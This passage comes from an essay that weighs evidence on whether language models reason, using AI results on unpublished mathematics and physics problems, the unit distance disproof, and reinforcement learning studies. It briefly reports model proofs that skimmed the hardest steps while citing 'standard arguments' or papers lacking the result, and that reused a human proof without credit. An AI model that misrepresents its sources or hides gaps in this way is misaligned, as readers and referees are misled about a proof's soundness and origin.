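This precedent fits a model's explanations of answers it has already given better than its written reasoning. Maier's volunteers explained themselves after tying the cords, so their explanations couldn't have helped them do it. Written reasoning comes before the answer and can help produce it, as counting on your fingers can. Kambhampati and colleagues make the same distinction, and point out that people give after-the-fact explanations to teach or convince a listener.

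Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer in a particular case. Suppose a model tracks a ball under cups by writing its positions as "3, 5, 2, 2, 4". Researchers could stop it after the second number, change the 5 to a 1 and let it continue. A model that relies on what it has written would then continue with "1, 4, 2" and put the ball under the wrong cup. A model that still ended at 4 would either have noticed the error or have found the answer some other way.

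## Whether models reach results that their training text does not contain

Changing a line of a model's working can show whether a particular answer depended on that line. Another test for reasoning is to ask a question that nobody has answered publicly, so the model has no answer to recall. If models only reproduce what people have written, they should almost never get such questions right, or their right answers should be familiar pieces in a new order.

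Bender has replied that the word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" already allows for novelty. A random process can easily produce text that nobody has written. But hardly any new text is correct, so randomness does not explain why a model's new text is correct when it is. For example, shuffling the sentences of a proof almost never produces a new proof, though the resulting text is nearly always new.

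Critics usually explain such results as recombination, a term that, like mimicry, they need to define before they see the results. In the broadest sense, all mathematics is recombination, because even the most original proof uses existing definitions and theorems. A critic who uses the word that way can apply it to anything a model does. In the narrowest sense, it means putting new names or numbers into a known solution, and a single proof by a model that required more would refute the claim that models only recombine. Much of what mathematicians do lies in between, such as adapting a method to conditions it wasn't designed for, or using a method from one field in another.

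### First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research in *First Proof*. They had answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had kept the proofs off the internet and out of their talks. They posted the answers encrypted and planned to reveal them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including systems that search the web.

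The organizers hadn't specified how to grade the answers, and the scores were open to dispute. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the models solved at least six of the ten problems, counting a problem as solved if any model solved it. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy and, for some problems, had picked the best of a few attempts by hand. It also withdrew one solution that it had at first thought was correct. Scientific American described the early results as lukewarm. In the same article, the mathematician Daniel Litt said he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models.

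In the second round, which had stricter rules, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems for *First Proof Second Batch*. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Seven problems received at least one passing solution.

Richard Schwartz, who wrote one of the seven problems, defined beforehand what would count as recombination. He had already proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, which is made by joining the strip's ends after a half twist. For First Proof, he divided the strip into triangles and allowed each triangle to change shape in certain ways, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate its argument. He said a correct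 solution that didn't resemble his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Several solutions followed his wording almost line by line and kept his labels without citing his paper. By his standard this was the less impressive outcome. Translating the proof still took more than retrieval, because a proof about paper that can't stretch doesn't automatically hold for triangles that can. The pupil who adapted the proof about the square root of 2 did something similar.

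On another problem, about an equation that describes a randomly disturbed quantity, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees also noticed that solutions often set out the routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest one only briefly, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. One would expect the same pattern in an imitation of a proof.

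### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for theoretical physics calculations whose answers were unpublished and impossible to guess. They describe the 50 problems they collected as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result using known techniques. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one.

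OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 problems right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers at first marked several of those answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked them, they found mistakes in their own solutions.

One of the problems concerns black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper works in five dimensions. The solver has to derive the equations again for four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking special care where the usual methods fail. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 incorrectly used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, but Astra adapted them correctly.

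Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. Several of these need detailed formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized much of that literature. Astra's success therefore depends on both recall and reasoning in the working sense.

Each system attempted the problems only once. Some specialists had used AI tools when preparing their solutions, so some answers may have leaked, but a leak is unlikely to explain the cases where Astra was right and the specialist's solution was wrong.

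The test covers one part of research. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current systems are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard, and that the new problems these systems propose are often about details that physicists find dull.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

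Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Since 3² + 4² = 5², each point in a large grid has 12 others at distance 5: four along the grid lines, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 are at distance 1, which gives about 6n pairs. At distance √325 there are 24 such points, and longer distances can give more. With the best choices, Erdős got

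n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved this. The model was not built for mathematics, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. It showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

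The construction starts from Erdős's grid, where we can treat the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Among these numbers 5 is not prime, because it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly one unit from zero, so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. Each further prime that splits provides more such steps. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes.

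The model did the reverse. It kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. If f measures the size of the number system, the construction gives at most about A^f points and at least about B^f unit pairs, where A and B stay the same as f grows. The number of pairs is then at least about

n^(log B / log A)

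With the invented values A = 100 and B = 200, the exponent would be 1.15 for any number of points. The conjecture fails whenever B is larger than A.

Keeping B above A is the hard part, because number systems usually get sparser as they grow, which spreads the points out. But number theorists have known since Golod and Shafarevich's work in the 1960s that some infinite towers of number systems avoid this.

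### Old ideas and new ones

Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and gave their opinions. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace its main ingredients to earlier work. These include the towers, which others had used to build codes and pack spheres, as well as a way to find many numbers of length 1 and a way to control how primes split. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit. Researchers have also translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

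Sawin explains why people had missed the step. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more of its points. He calculated that this gives Erdős's original bound again, whichever system one chooses, so the results give no reason to try larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the system's size grow, but he found the idea intimidating because it often doesn't work out.

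Most of what people had written about the problem assumed that Erdős was right, so a model that only continued the usual discussion would have tried to prove him right. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that most of it was a search for a counterexample. This is evidence that retrieval doesn't fully explain the result. Shankar thinks the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

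Other contributors were more reserved. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, extension of Erdős's. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together, but they had no particular reason to.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much a proof adds to what experts know. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, written as k bits, and let t be the time the reconstruction takes. Without hints, the expert could try every possible series, so a rough measure of difficulty is

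2^k + t

The hint "look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. It should count as more here, because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. Gowers guesses that the AI's unit distance proof needs a fairly short series of hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related problem would need a longer one. He would still have recommended the AI's proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field, without hesitation.

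This is rough, as Gowers says, but it turns "mere recombination" into a matter of degree. A critic could predict that models will never find proofs that need more than a certain number of bits, and then check that prediction against later results.

### The results that followed

Much larger results came within months. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems, 63% of which it counts as fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this perhaps the biggest day in the history of mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the spacing of the prime numbers and had been open for more than 150 years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized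 Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate computer checks of the proof's 17 million lines found no errors.

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier played down AI's mathematical results as counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. His point about counterexamples has some merit. Gowers at first misheard the unit distance result as a proof of the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until it got lucky.

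But most of the later results aren't counterexamples. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that, on the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had found in the previous decade.

Luck doesn't explain much either. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens. If one attempt takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow 1,000 attempts. Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts can make success at most 1,000 times as likely. That is equivalent to about ten bits of hints on Gowers's scale, and the rest of the information needed to reach the result has to come from the model.

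The claim about known techniques is harder to test because experts disagree about how original the results are. One of the October papers shows that a large region contains none of the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality, since the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of the "clever new ideas" in all 372. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was developed from an argument that had worked in a simpler setting. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then found steps that astonished him.

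Human mathematicians also build on known techniques. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," Litt told Scientific American. An article from the Mathematical Association of America plays down the unit distance proof as known approaches applied with great persistence, but adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. If using known techniques shows that a model doesn't reason, then most mathematicians don't reason either.

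A stronger deflationary claim is that models answer questions but don't come up with them or invent the theories that make answers possible. Both First Proof papers say that such work is at least as important as proving things, but neither tests it. The published successes also omit the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but a reader who saw only the 372 papers would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

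### Ideas without credit

Wood also complained that the AI's paper on unit distances didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. She says readers would assume that a human author who left out those citations had come up with the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model that has in some sense read everything. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's written reasoning suggests that it drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asks whether mathematicians who post their work freely intend companies to profit from it this way.

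Missing citations also make novelty harder to judge. The referees could recognize the borrowed proof in the Möbius problem because the proof's author had set the question. When the source is less familiar, readers may credit the model with someone else's idea.

The complaint is a good reason to search the literature before calling a step new, as the nine mathematicians did. It doesn't show that the models can't reason, since people who plagiarize can reason too.

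### What reinforcement learning adds

Someone could accept all these discoveries but reply that the models behind them no longer purely imitate human text, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for success rather than for resemblance to it. On this view, the discoveries provide little evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

The reply gives up the claim that the leading models of 2026 merely imitate. It also assumes that reinforcement learning adds abilities instead of bringing out ones that the pretrained model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after such training by giving each many attempts at every problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

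1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After further training, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the pretrained model solves 1% of the problems on average, and the further-trained model solves 54%. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solves about 92% at least once, while the further-trained model solves only 60%. Yue and colleagues found a similar reversal on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that the further training mostly made models better at picking solutions they could already produce.

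If they are right, the reply about pure imitators is hard to defend, because the ability to solve these problems would come from pretraining, the stage that "imitation" describes best.

Later work disputes their conclusion. Many mathematics tests ask for a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its working was correct too, and found that the trained model stayed ahead of the original. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

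The two sides may also be using "ability" differently. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model will complete the proof about two times in three. Training has made the proof obtainable in practice, though one could also say that it only brought out an existing ability, since the pretrained model could already take every step. Claims that a model already had an ability should therefore state how many attempts it is allowed.

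### Models that know nothing after a chosen year

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text from before 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that did so could not have read the theory in its training text.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. The Ranke-4B models, from a group of historians and economists, learned from text that ends at various years between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), learned from English text published before 1931, which contains no Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. Its developers showed it a few examples of Python and asked it to write more, and it managed only very simple programs. In one case it received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it correctly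 wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

No language model trained only on old text seems to have reached a major discovery made after that text was written. This is weak evidence that imitation can't lead to such a discovery, because these models are small and learned from far less text than current chatbots. Any apparent success would also need careful checking, since misdated scans and modern introductions to old books can add later knowledge to the training text.
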